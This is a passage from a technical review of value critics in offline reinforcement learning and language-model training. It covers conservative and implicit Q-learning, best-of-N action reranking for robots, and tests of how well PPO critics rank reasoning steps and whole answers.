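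*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up on Atari games, found that the best-performing offline methods also had stable value estimates. One remedy for overestimation is to choose only among actions sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. Other methods instead change how the critic is trained.

Taking a minimum over several critics is not enough by itself to prevent overestimation. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared predicted with actual returns on three datasets for the hopping robot. The table gives the predicted return minus the actual return, with the paper's own method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), in the last column.

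| Dataset | Minimum of 2 critics | Minimum of 20 critics | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | +3.7 million | +24,050 | −43 |
| Mixed policies | +15 million | +2,470 | −11 |
| Medium policy | +26 trillion | +885,000 | −7 |

Taking the minimum of several critics' values helps only if at least one of those values is reasonable, and on unseen actions all of them can be far too high, even with twenty critics. Multiple critics help when something else keeps the policy near the data. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) tested one, two and four critics in that setting. A single critic sometimes failed to produce a good policy, and four had only a small advantage over two.

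### Conservative Q-learning

CQL adds a penalty to the usual squared error. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the policy that produced the data $\mathcal{D}$. For a finite set of actions, the main version minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the highest estimates. The next term raises the estimates of actions that are common in the data, so a high estimate for an unseen action is only pushed down. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a large enough $\alpha$, the average estimate over the policy's actions is no higher than the true average, though individual estimates can still be too high.

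What does this do to the ranking of candidates? If the critic can fit each action separately and we hold the targets fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives, for every action in the data,

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right), \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, two equally common actions whose targets differ by 1 get scores that differ by only about 0.5, because the better action has the larger $p$ and so the larger penalty. The better action still scores higher, but a smaller random error can now reverse the order. If two actions have equal targets but one makes up 90% of the data and the other 10%, the common one scores about 1.3 higher. The penalty therefore shrinks some real differences and adds differences that reflect only how often an action appears. Kumar and colleagues prove a related result, that CQL widens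 the gap between the data's actions and the ones it penalizes. This protects against extrapolation error, but it also penalizes a rare action that really is better.

### Implicit Q-learning

Another approach is to keep unseen actions out of the target. The simplest version uses the recorded next action, $a'$, so the target is $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. The critic then learns the value of the policy that produced the data. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, found that choosing actions with such a critic could match more elaborate methods on some benchmark tasks, but only after they added a penalty on unseen actions. In an example without the penalty, the critic's estimates depended little on the action and resembled a state value $V(s)$, which is useless for choosing between actions.

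Implicit Q-learning (IQL) aims higher, at the value of the best action the data contains. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a state value $V$ with a lopsided squared error, and then use it in the target for $Q$:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\quad u = Q(s,a)-V(s),$$
$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

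The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $V$ is above $Q$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally, and $V$ becomes the average of $Q$ over the recorded actions. At $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pulls $V$ towards the values of the better actions. The resulting $V$ is called an *expectile*. If half the recorded actions are worth 1 and half are worth 0, $V$ equals $\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the maximum of $Q$ over the recorded actions, without evaluating $Q$ on unseen ones.

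Kostrikov and colleagues use a separate $V$ so that the expectile reflects differences between actions rather than luck in what follows them. Otherwise, a risky action that ended well once by chance would look good. On six maze tasks that require combining parts of different recorded routes, IQL scored a total of 378, compared with 304 for CQL and 125 for a method that only evaluates the policy that produced the data.

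A higher $\tau$ moves $V$ closer to the value of the best recorded actions, but it also brings back selection bias. If only 1% of the recorded actions are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, $V$ is 0.08 at $\tau = 0.9$ and reaches 0.5 only at $\tau = 0.99$. If all actions are worth 0 and the critic's errors are +1 or −1 with equal probability, $V$ is 0.8 at $\tau = 0.9$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and limiting the effect of noise. In tests from *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting $\tau$ too high cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

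IQL avoids evaluating unseen actions only during training. It normally produces its policy by imitating the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high advantages. An engineer who instead uses the trained critic to rank newly sampled actions may again be relying on extrapolation.

### Critics trained on observed outcomes

Critics for language models usually learn from the final rewards of the current policy's responses. In the simplest version, the target is the observed reward. It contains neither a maximum nor an estimate from the critic, so training can't pass an overestimate back to earlier states as Q-learning does. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested using more of the observed rewards in the target to reduce overestimation.

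Many PPO implementations mix the critic's later predictions into its training targets, but those predictions are for text that the policy wrote, whether or not the critic rates it highly. In the robot example, a policy that takes the three actions in B equally often would produce an average target of 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3)/3 = 0, which is correct. The critic's errors can still spread backwards, but the targets don't take a maximum, which would bias those errors upwards.

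The policy also has less incentive to exploit the critic's errors. Plain PPO subtracts the same value from the final reward whichever token comes next, so an error in that value doesn't favour one token over another on average. When later predictions enter the advantage, passages the critic overrates can temporarily attract the policy, but new responses then show how those passages turn out.

These critics make mistakes for other reasons. A solution of several thousand tokens may receive a single reward of 0 or 1, which serves as the target at every position, both before and after the decisive error. The outcomes are also noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, the average of 100 attempts from the same text has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and training rarely includes more than one attempt from the same half-written solution. The critic therefore has to generalize from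 other texts, and its estimates can be too high or too low. They can also lag behind the policy, which tends to make them too low if the policy is improving.

Best-of-N can still turn these errors into overestimates, because it takes its own maximum over the critic's estimates after training (the optimizer's curse). But that bias enters once per selection and doesn't build up through the critic's training targets.

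## Choosing actions with a critic in offline reinforcement learning and robotics

A critic trained on recorded experience is least reliable on actions that the recordings don't contain. Offline methods can keep such actions away from the critic by having an imitation model propose the candidates, so that the critic only compares movements that resemble recorded ones. The procedure is:

1. Train a generative model $\mu(a \mid s)$ to imitate the recorded actions.
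2. Train a critic $Q(s,a)$ on the same recordings.
3. In the current state, sample $N$ actions from $\mu$.
4. Score each action with $Q$ and carry out the one with the highest score.
5. Observe the new state and return to step 3.

Small improvements in selection compound in robotics because a robot selects a movement at every step, rather than once per prompt, as in best-of-N over whole answers. If a task takes 60 steps, all of which must go right, and the imitation model picks a suitable movement 95% of the time, it completes the task in about 5% of attempts. If the model instead samples two movements at each step and the critic always picks a suitable one when there is one, 1 step in 400 goes wrong and the success rate rises to 86%.

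Mistakes can also recur at every step. If 1% of the proposed movements are unlike anything in the data, a batch of 32 contains at least one of them 28% of the time. If the critic greatly overrates such movements, the robot will make one at more than a quarter of its steps.

### From BCQ to IDQL

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) in the same paper that described extrapolation error. Its imitation model is a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into plausible actions for a given state. A second network adjusts each sampled action by at most $\Phi$ in each dimension to raise its estimated value, and BCQ carries out the adjusted action with the highest estimate. BCQ is close to plain imitation with one sample and no adjustment, and it becomes Q-learning, with the same extrapolation errors, when the number of samples and the size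 of the adjustments are unlimited.

BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every test, including the three where an ordinary actor-critic agent had failed. In a fourth test, an expert policy collected the data while taking 30% of its actions at random and adding heavy noise to the rest. BCQ strongly outperformed that noisy policy, while plain imitation did poorly.

The paper also varied $\Phi$ on expert data. As $\Phi$ grew, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable, which fits the idea that straying from the recorded actions causes both problems. But BCQ also uses the adjusted candidates to compute its training targets, so varying $\Phi$ changed the critic as well as the choice of action.

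Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the adjustment network. The name stands for expected-max Q-learning, after the critic's target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le N} Q(s',a'_i)\Big], \qquad a'_i \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s').$$

Suppose that in the next state, 10% of the imitation model's samples are actions worth 1 and the rest are actions worth 0. The expected maximum over $N$ samples is then $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 0.10 for one sample, 0.41 for 5 and 0.93 for 25. With $N = 1$, the critic estimates the value of the recorded behaviour. As $N$ grows, the target approaches that of Q-learning restricted to actions the model can produce.

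Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that if the values are exact, EMaQ's critic gives the true return of the policy that samples $N$ actions and takes the one with the highest value, using the same $N$ as in training. They also prove that a larger $N$ never gives a worse policy.

With neural networks, taking more samples sometimes lowered returns. In tests on simulated walking robots with seven values of $N$ from 5 to 400, returns rose with $N$ on some datasets but tended to fall on data that combined a half-trained and a fully trained policy. A small $N$ was often enough to raise returns substantially. On one dataset of purely random actions, taking the best of five at each step raised the return from about 0 to about 2,000.

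EMaQ's results depended heavily on the imitation model. The standard model generates an action one dimension at a time, conditioning each dimension on the earlier ones. When Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced it with a variational autoencoder, the results were much worse and never improved steadily as $N$ increased, even though the two models performed almost identically when they acted alone. An imitation model's own success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a source of candidates. This is likely because an occasional strange sample does little harm when the model acts alone, but a critic can select such a sample from every batch.

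*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents selecting from behaviour candidates (SfBC), a method that uses a diffusion model to turn random noise into an action by removing the noise in steps. The paper illustrates the need for a flexible imitation model with a car that can earn the same reward by driving to either end of a road. In half the recordings the car drives left, and in the other half it drives right. A policy that can represent only one cluster of actions tends to choose an action between the two, which leaves the car where it is. SfBC always reached an end in time, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) with its usual policy scored 15.7 out of 100. When the data contained only the drives to one end, both methods scored 100.

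SfBC samples candidates during training too, but it weights them by $e^{\alpha Q}$, so high-scoring actions count for more but the highest one doesn't decide the estimate alone. When the policy acts, it takes the highest-scoring of 32 candidates. For walking robots, it instead averages the four highest-scoring actions, which Chen and colleagues found more stable. Averaging makes the result depend less on one overrated action, but it would fail in the car example if the top four included both directions.

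*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) trains IQL's critic on recorded actions only and separately trains a diffusion model by plain imitation. The critic scores the diffusion model's samples only when the robot acts. On six maze tasks, IDQL scored 475 out of 600, compared with 378 for IQL with its usual policy. It also took about an hour to train, compared with 13 hours for SfBC. On nine walking tasks, IDQL scored 739 and IQL scored 692, but a diffusion policy trained directly against its critic scored 791.

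Because of this separation, IDQL's critic doesn't estimate the return of the policy IDQL runs. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that IQL's values are those of a less greedy policy, which samples recorded actions but gives those scored above $V$ a weight $\tau/(1-\tau)$ times as large as the others. IDQL could sample from this policy, but taking the highest-scoring candidate worked better in practice.

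### Extraction is often the bottleneck

A critic may rank actions well while the policy makes poor use of the ranking. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested how much this matters by training a critic first and then extracting a policy from it in three ways:

- **Weighted imitation** is IQL's usual method, which favours recorded actions with high advantages.
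- **Best-of-N** takes the highest-scoring of an imitation policy's samples.
- **Constrained gradient training** adjusts a policy network to raise the critic's score, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

The study included more than 15,000 training runs across eight environments, with two kinds of critic in each. It varied the amounts of data for the critic and the policy separately. The policy extraction method often affected performance more than the critic's training objective did. The exception was a large maze in which rewards were rare and the recordings were long and far from optimal.

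Best-of-N usually came second. Constrained gradient training had a higher average than best-of-N in 13 of the 16 combinations of environment and critic, tied with it in two, and had a lower average in one. Best-of-N beat weighted imitation in nine combinations and lost to it in six.

The largest gaps appeared on data from exploratory policies. On a simulated walker with an IQL critic, weighted imitation scored 99, best-of-N 140 and gradient training 191. All three methods used the same critic objective, so the gap reflects how they used the scores. Gradient training can move towards actions that the imitation policy rarely or never proposes, but best-of-N can't. Park and colleagues also tried a small correction at the moment of acting, which shifts the policy's action in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest:

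$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

On many tasks this worked better than best-of-N. But letting the policy move away from the sampled actions brings back the risk of extrapolation, so the penalty and the step size $\beta$ have to balance keeping the policy where the critic is accurate with leaving it room to improve.

### Reranking an imitation policy on 30 tasks

Best-of-N did much better in an August 2026 study by Lin, Shan and colleagues, *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a policy shouldn't train against its critic at all when the data are fixed, because no new experience can correct the critic's errors.

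They tested this on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which the policy is given a goal to reach. They used six environments with five tasks each, including navigating mazes with ant-like and humanoid robots, moving cubes, and solving a puzzle. They trained an imitation policy for a million training steps and then froze it. The policy generated proposals using flow matching, a method related to diffusion. They then trained a critic for another million training steps. At each step of a task, the system carried out the proposal that the critic scored highest.

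Reranking with an IQL critic averaged 68.49% success, compared with 47.89% for a policy trained with guidance from an IQL critic and about 14% for the imitation policy alone. Reranking with a plain Q-learning critic reached about 61%, even though that critic's training does not penalize unseen actions.

The gain with IQL varied widely between environments. Success on Puzzle-4x4 rose from 28% to 84%, which accounts for almost half of the improvement in the average. It rose from 19% to 50% in the humanoid maze, but only from 31% to 34% in the large ant maze. With an IQL critic, Park and colleagues had likewise found best-of-N and gradient training equally good in a large ant maze with goals. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their averages suggest, since the largest gains came in environments that the earlier study didn't include.

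The 68.49% figure is also somewhat optimistic, because Lin and colleagues chose $N$ separately for each task from six values, using the same five-run averages that they then reported. This is the optimizer's curse applied to settings instead of actions. Results with one $N$ for all five tasks in an environment give some idea of the size of the effect. The best single value gives 78% on Puzzle-4x4, compared with the reported 84%, and 77% on Cube-Double, which involves moving two cubes, compared with 79%. Some of the difference may be real, because the best $N$ can vary between tasks, but the improvement on both environments remains with a single $N$.

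On four of the 30 tasks, the chosen value was $N = 1$, which means no selection. On one of these, the second ant-maze task, the reranking system scored 11%, while the same imitation policies scored 24% in their own evaluation. The critic can't have caused that difference, because it had only one action to choose from, so the gap shows how noisy results on individual tasks can be.

Contrastive reinforcement learning, a different way of training the policy against a critic, beat every reranking method in two environments. Its critic learns to distinguish between states that the recorded behaviour later reaches and states that it doesn't. Contrastive reinforcement learning scored 88% in the large ant maze, where the best reranking method scored 49%, and 69% in the humanoid maze, where the best reranking method scored 61%. But it scored below 1% on Puzzle-4x4 and averaged 42.5% overall.

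### Success by number of candidates

The table shows success rates, in percent, for different numbers of candidates, all with IQL critics. The last column shows results for best-of-N applied to the policy already trained with the critic's guidance.

| Candidates | Cube-Double, imitation policy | Puzzle-4x4, imitation policy | Puzzle-4x4, critic-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 ± 1.74 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 32.0 ± 4.7 |
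| 2 | 69.33 ± 1.12 | 32.0 ± 2.2 | 63.6 ± 2.7 |
| 4 | 77.07 ± 1.86 | 64.4 ± 6.7 | 71.6 ± 10.6 |
| 8 | 69.33 ± 1.33 | 75.6 ± 6.2 | 64.9 ± 2.3 |
| 16 | 68.80 ± 2.97 | 78.2 ± 7.7 | 68.9 ± 8.3 |
| 32 | 62.40 ± 2.61 | 76.4 ± 4.1 | 66.2 ± 6.7 |

On Cube-Double, adding a second candidate raised the success rate from 5% to 69%. The gain must come from the critic's ranking, because choosing at random among 32 candidates gave only 6.67%. The success rate peaked at four candidates and then fell by about 15 points, though even with 32 candidates it remained far above that of the policy without selection. The system generated and scored all the candidates in parallel, and each decision took only about half a millisecond.

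On Puzzle-4x4, best-of-N raised the critic-trained policy's success rate from 32.0% to 71.6%. With one, two or four candidates, this policy did better than the imitation policy. Its training had already shifted it towards actions the critic rates highly, so even a small batch was likely to contain a good one. With eight or more candidates, the imitation policy did better.

Lin and colleagues say that the critic-trained policy performs best with eight candidates and worse with more, and they take this as evidence that the critic's errors have distorted the policy. But in their figures, the success rate peaks at four candidates, then falls, rises and falls again. The highest value has an error bar of 10.6 points, so these figures don't establish a decline.

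The same caution applies to comparing the two peaks, 78.2% and 71.6%. If the error bars are standard deviations over five runs, as in the main results, the peaks differ by about one standard error. The evidence is stronger when the number of candidates is held fixed, since the imitation policy leads by about 10 points, or roughly three standard errors, at both 8 and 32 candidates.

Training against a critic may distort a policy's actions, which could explain why the imitation policy can overtake the other one. Lin and colleagues looked for this distortion directly in another environment, where an ant-like robot moves a ball. They marked out a region meant to contain 95% of the imitation policy's actions and counted how many of each policy's actions fell outside it. The shares were 6.8% for imitation, 31.3% for a policy trained by critic-weighted imitation and 16.8% for one trained to maximize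 the critic's score. Actions outside the region also tended to have higher critic scores. This supports the claim that training against a critic moves the policy towards unusual, highly rated actions, although the measurement reduces each action to two dimensions and doesn't establish whether the actions were bad.

They attribute this to the feedback loop between policy and critic. IQL's critic learns only from recorded actions, so its errors can harm the policy, but the policy can't add to those errors. A simpler effect may also contribute. A policy already trained against a critic gains less when the same critic selects among its candidates, because those candidates are more alike and the policy has already learned some of the critic's mistakes.

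### Do unsupported actions cause the decline?

When more candidates make a robot do worse, the usual explanation is that larger batches contain more actions outside the data and the critic overrates some of them. Lin and colleagues explain their own results this way, but they infer it from the shape of the curve. They didn't check whether the actions chosen from 32 candidates were further from the data than those chosen from four, or whether the critic overrated them.

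The best evidence for the explanation comes from the earlier *IDQL* study, which changed the imitation model but trained the critic the same way. With a simple diffusion network, which produced many outliers on toy data, more candidates lowered the total score, especially in mazes. With a larger, better-regularized network that produced fewer outliers, more candidates raised scores on walking tasks and made little difference in mazes. The comparison of imitation models in *EMaQ* gives similar evidence. Both experiments show that whether more candidates help can depend on the model that proposes them. They don't prove that outliers were the reason, because a different network changes the whole distribution of proposals.

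How much success falls as candidates are added also depends on the critic. On Cube-Double, Lin and colleagues reranked actions from the same imitation policy with a second critic, trained by a method for long tasks that combines value estimates for shorter stretches. With that critic, success peaked at 26% with four candidates and fell to 11% with 32, a loss of more than half, compared with about a fifth for the IQL critic. The proposals came from the same source, so the difference must come from how the critics scored them. Some of the scoring errors may involve actions well inside the data, since a critic can also misrank ordinary movements. To separate these from errors on actions far from the data, researchers could record the chosen actions at each $N$, measure how far they are from the data, and compare their scores with the returns that follow.

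### The candidates set the ceiling

Even a perfect critic can only choose from the movements the imitation policy proposes. If a necessary movement appears in 1% of samples, a batch needs 69 candidates to have an even chance of containing it, and if it appears in 0.1%, the batch needs 693. Enlarging the batch increases the expected number of rare bad movements in the same proportion as rare good ones, so the critic has more chances to choose a bad one by mistake.

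Lin and colleagues name this coverage problem as their method's main limitation. The walker results from Park and colleagues suggest how much it can hurt performance, since best-of-N scored only 140 while gradient training scored 191 with the same critic. The 88% success rate of contrastive reinforcement learning in the ant maze is weaker evidence, because that method differs in its critic as well as in how it trains the policy.

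### Critics for robot models that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers train most of these models by imitation, and many are expensive to retrain, so adding a critic to a frozen model is an attractive alternative. V-GPS, which Lin and colleagues cite as an earlier example of their approach, trains a separate critic on robot recordings and uses it to rerank the actions that a general-purpose policy proposes.

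*Hume* (2025) builds the critic into the policy. Its main network proposes several action chunks, which are short sequences of movements. An additional output, the value-query head, estimates each chunk's value from the same network's representation of the images and the instruction. A smaller, faster policy then refines the highest-scoring chunk into the movements the robot carries out. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier vision-language-action models, including π0, in simulation and on real robots. That comparison alone doesn't show how much the value-query head contributes, because Hume also adds the second policy.

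By contrast, *RoboMonkey* (2025) uses an external scorer, a separate vision-language model trained to judge which of several proposed actions is best.

*Value Vision-Language-Action Planning & Search* (2026), or V-VLAPS, uses a value estimate to guide a tree search, which tries sequences of actions in a simulator and explores the promising branches more. In the baseline version, the policy's own probabilities guide the search, so it can waste many simulations when the policy favours a bad action. V-VLAPS adds a small value network that takes the internal representation of the frozen Octo model as input and estimates how well the task will turn out from a given state. On the LIBERO set of simulated manipulation tasks, this raised success rates by more than five percentage points and used 5–15% fewer simulations. An overestimate is less dangerous here than in best-of-N, because the search can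 follow a highly rated branch in the simulator and find that it fails. But this only works if the simulator matches the robot's surroundings.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the critic's gradient to guide the policy as it generates an action. This can produce actions that the policy would rarely have sampled on its own.

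## How well a language model's critic ranks the model's own answers

Researchers usually judge a robot's critic by how often the robot completes its task. With a language model, they can test the critic's ranking directly, because they can return to any point in a partial solution, have the policy finish it many times, and count how often it succeeds. In these tests, PPO critics ranked single reasoning steps little better than guessing. A critic that ranked whole solutions to the same problem did much better.

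### Choosing the best of five next steps

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, tested whether a PPO critic could pick out the most promising next step. They sampled five possible next steps from a point in a maths solution by DeepSeekMath 7B, and estimated the true value of each by averaging the rewards of 256 continuations. The critic was correct if it gave its highest value to the step with the highest success rate, so guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The critic's accuracy stayed near 20% for most of training and improved only slightly.

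This critic's *explained variance*, the share of the variation in its training targets that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, so it was well trained by the usual measure. But a critic can score well on this measure without distinguishing between attempts at the same problem. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that always outputs the problem's success rate has an explained variance of 0.64, even though it gives all five next steps the same value.

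Explained variance can also mislead when the target contains the critic's own later predictions. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, explained variance against such a target quickly approached 1 because the critic was largely predicting its own output, yet training remained unstable. Explained variance was more realistic when measured against the observed rewards.

The five-step test is hard even for a good critic, because most steps barely change the chance of success. If two steps have true success rates of 62% and 58%, comparing success rates over even 256 continuations from each would rank them correctly only about 82% of the time. A critic with independent errors on the two steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, would rank them correctly 61% of the time.

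This doesn't fully explain the critic's errors. VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues' training method, replaces the critic with an average over a few continuations, nine by default. These averages identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training. Nine continuations can't reliably distinguish a 62% chance of success from a 58% chance, so many test cases must have contained either large differences, which the critic missed, or ties. If all five steps lead to certain success, the result depends on how the test counts ties.

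### Following the value through one answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether a critic's value rises when a solution gets better and falls when it gets worse. At five points during the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they had the policy write eight responses to each of 64 training problems. They then ran up to 128 continuations from each of nine positions in every response, spaced evenly from 10% to 90% of its length. The difference in success rate between two neighbouring positions shows whether the passage between them helped. *Sign accuracy* is how often the critic's value moved in the same direction as the success rate, and guessing would give 50%.

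The PPO critic's sign accuracy was 50.34% at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the policy wrote the false claim that an equation had only one solution. Its chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's value estimate rose by about 4 points.

As in the five-step test, a perfect critic wouldn't score 100%, because many true changes are too small for 128 continuations to measure. The metric also gives a change of 1 point the same weight as a change of 99. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only changes larger than one standard error.

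They also trained several critics on a single frozen policy, so that the critics didn't have to keep up with a changing model:

| Critic | All nonzero changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

Cross-entropy is a training loss for probabilities that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The TPPO critic also has a different structure, which comes from Bayes' rule. If $V_t$ is the chance of success before token $a_t$, then

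$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid \text{failure})}.$$

For example, a solution with a 60% chance of success has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next token is three times as common in attempts that succeed as in those that fail, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1 and the chance of success to 82%. A standard critic predicts each value separately, while TPPO's critic outputs an increment at each token, adds up the increments so far, and converts the total into a probability.

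The critic's sign accuracy of 52.71% is a small but probably real improvement over guessing (95% confidence interval 51.67% to 53.77%). Yet the policy trained with this critic averaged 8.4 points higher on seven maths benchmarks than one trained with ordinary PPO, so sign accuracy misses much of what makes a critic useful for training. Sign accuracy also compares points within one answer rather than the different answers that best-of-N chooses among.

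### Ranking whole answers to the same problem

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured that second kind of comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with PPO and saved nine versions of the critic, from step 100 to step 900. Ten versions of the policy then each wrote 32 solutions to the same 512 problems, and every critic scored every solution at its last token. They mainly wanted to use a frozen critic as the reward for further training.

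They report the AUROC over all problems together and within problems. They calculated the within-problem AUROC separately for each problem that had both correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged the results. The table shows the AUROCs of five of the nine critics, each averaged over the ten policies.

| Critic's training step | Overall | Within problems, all attempts | Within problems, finished attempts only |
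|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.913 | 0.765 | 0.608 |
| 300 | 0.930 | 0.789 | 0.667 |
| 500 | 0.937 | 0.796 | 0.683 |
| 700 | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.729 |
| 900 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.757 |

The critic ranks answers much better than a rule that prefers shorter solutions, which had a within-problem AUROC of 0.583 over all attempts. The critic also improved throughout training.

The last column matters most for best-of-N. Li and colleagues cut solutions off at 5,120 tokens, and between 19% and 54% of attempts reached the limit, depending on the policy. Only 8–14% of these were correct, so a critic's ranking can improve a lot if it places unfinished attempts below finished ones. That improvement doesn't help an engineer choose among finished answers.

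The critics also ranked attempts well when only the cut-off ones were compared, with an AUROC of 0.835 at step 900. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the critics aren't simply detecting truncation. But the checker looks for a final answer in a box, so a cut-off attempt can normally count as correct only if it already contains a boxed answer. The critics may partly be detecting whether an answer has appeared.

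How much would an AUROC of 0.757 help? With two candidates, there is an exact answer. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the AUROC on that problem is $A$, best-of-2 is correct with probability

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)A.$$

The first term covers the case where both candidates are correct, and the second covers the case where only one is. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, a critic with $A = 0.757$ selects a correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice and 75% for a perfect critic. The critic captures a fraction $2A-1$ of the possible gain over random choice, which is 51% here. With many candidates, the result depends on the very highest scores, which AUROC barely measures.

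Li and colleagues also found that, among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. Selecting answers by this critic's scores will therefore favour a short wrong answer over a long wrong one, and sometimes over a long correct one.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from when the critic compares attempts. At the start of a problem, all attempts have the same value because the policy hasn't written anything. Their values diverge as the policy writes, and by the end each attempt is either right or wrong. Even a perfect critic would therefore do poorly at predicting which short beginnings lead to correct answers. Suppose that after 256 tokens, half the attempts at a problem have a 55% chance of success and the other half have a 45% chance. A critic that estimated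 these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.55 for predicting the final outcome.

Li and colleagues measured how the ranking develops by scoring the beginnings of 1,024 attempts at 128 problems. Of these problems, 46 had both successful and failed attempts.

| Tokens visible | Overall AUROC | Within problems | Within problems, attempts still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 0.521 |
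| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 0.603 |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 0.645 |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 0.700 |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 0.885 |

At 256 tokens, the critic already predicts outcomes very well when comparing attempts at different problems, but barely at all when comparing attempts at the same problem. Differences between problems account for 99.6% of the variation in its scores at that point. The last column shows that the later improvement isn't limited to finished attempts, although that column covers only 30 problems by 4,096 tokens and 12 by 5,120.

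In the five-step test, the critic has to make an even finer distinction than in the early rows of this table, because the five candidates differ in only one step. In the earlier example, a critic with errors of 0.1 ordered values of 0.62 and 0.58 correctly only 61% of the time. With errors of the same size, it would almost always rank a finished correct answer, worth 1, above a finished wrong one, worth 0. In practice, errors on finished answers are clearly larger than that, because otherwise the AUROC would be close to 1.

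A critic's ranking of attempts can improve even as its value errors grow. Early in a solution, a critic that outputs the problem's average success rate is nearly right for every attempt but can't rank them. Later, the true values move towards 0 and 1, which leaves more room for error but also creates larger differences for the critic to detect. This spread also helps explain why Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their critic's average error grew as solutions progressed. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data, while later ones are more varied.

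A drift in the critic's values could hurt the test along a single answer more than the comparison between answers. If the policy usually solves a problem, and most passages raise its chances a little while a few lower them a lot, a critic whose value drifts downwards as the text gets longer would get most of the directions wrong. This is one possible reason sign accuracy fell below 50%. If two answers have the same length, the drift affects both equally and leaves their order unchanged. The length bias in Li and colleagues' critic is consistent with such a drift, though it comes from a different model.

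The critic in *TPPO* also missed some very large drops that timing doesn't explain, such as the one at the false claim about the equation. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that standard PPO critics degenerate towards a coarse average over the group of responses to a prompt. A critic that degenerated completely would be useless for best-of-N, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that some critics retain useful information about the individual attempt.

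The studies also used different models and training methods, so part of the gap may come from the quality of the critics. Li and colleagues' critic had learned from 563,200 labelled attempts by step 800, and they made only one update per batch because repeated updates had destabilized earlier runs. Across their nine checkpoints, explained variance rose with within-problem AUROC, with a correlation of 0.91. Explained variance is therefore a convenient way to track progress within one run, but a similar figure in another run doesn't show that its critic can rank answers.

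### PPO's critic as a reranker

Sareen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PPO, sampled many solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and ranked the solutions with the PPO critic. The critic was usable for ranking but less effective than RL$^V$, their method of training the policy to judge its own solutions.

Averaging the critic's values over all tokens worked better than using the last value, even though the critic sees the whole solution only at the last token. Each value includes the network's error at that position, and averaging smooths out these errors. The average also includes early values that carry little information about the attempt, but these do limited harm because they are nearly the same for every solution to the problem and mostly cancel when solutions are compared. This was a single test with a small model, so averaging may not be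 better in general. Li and colleagues got their results with the value at the last token.

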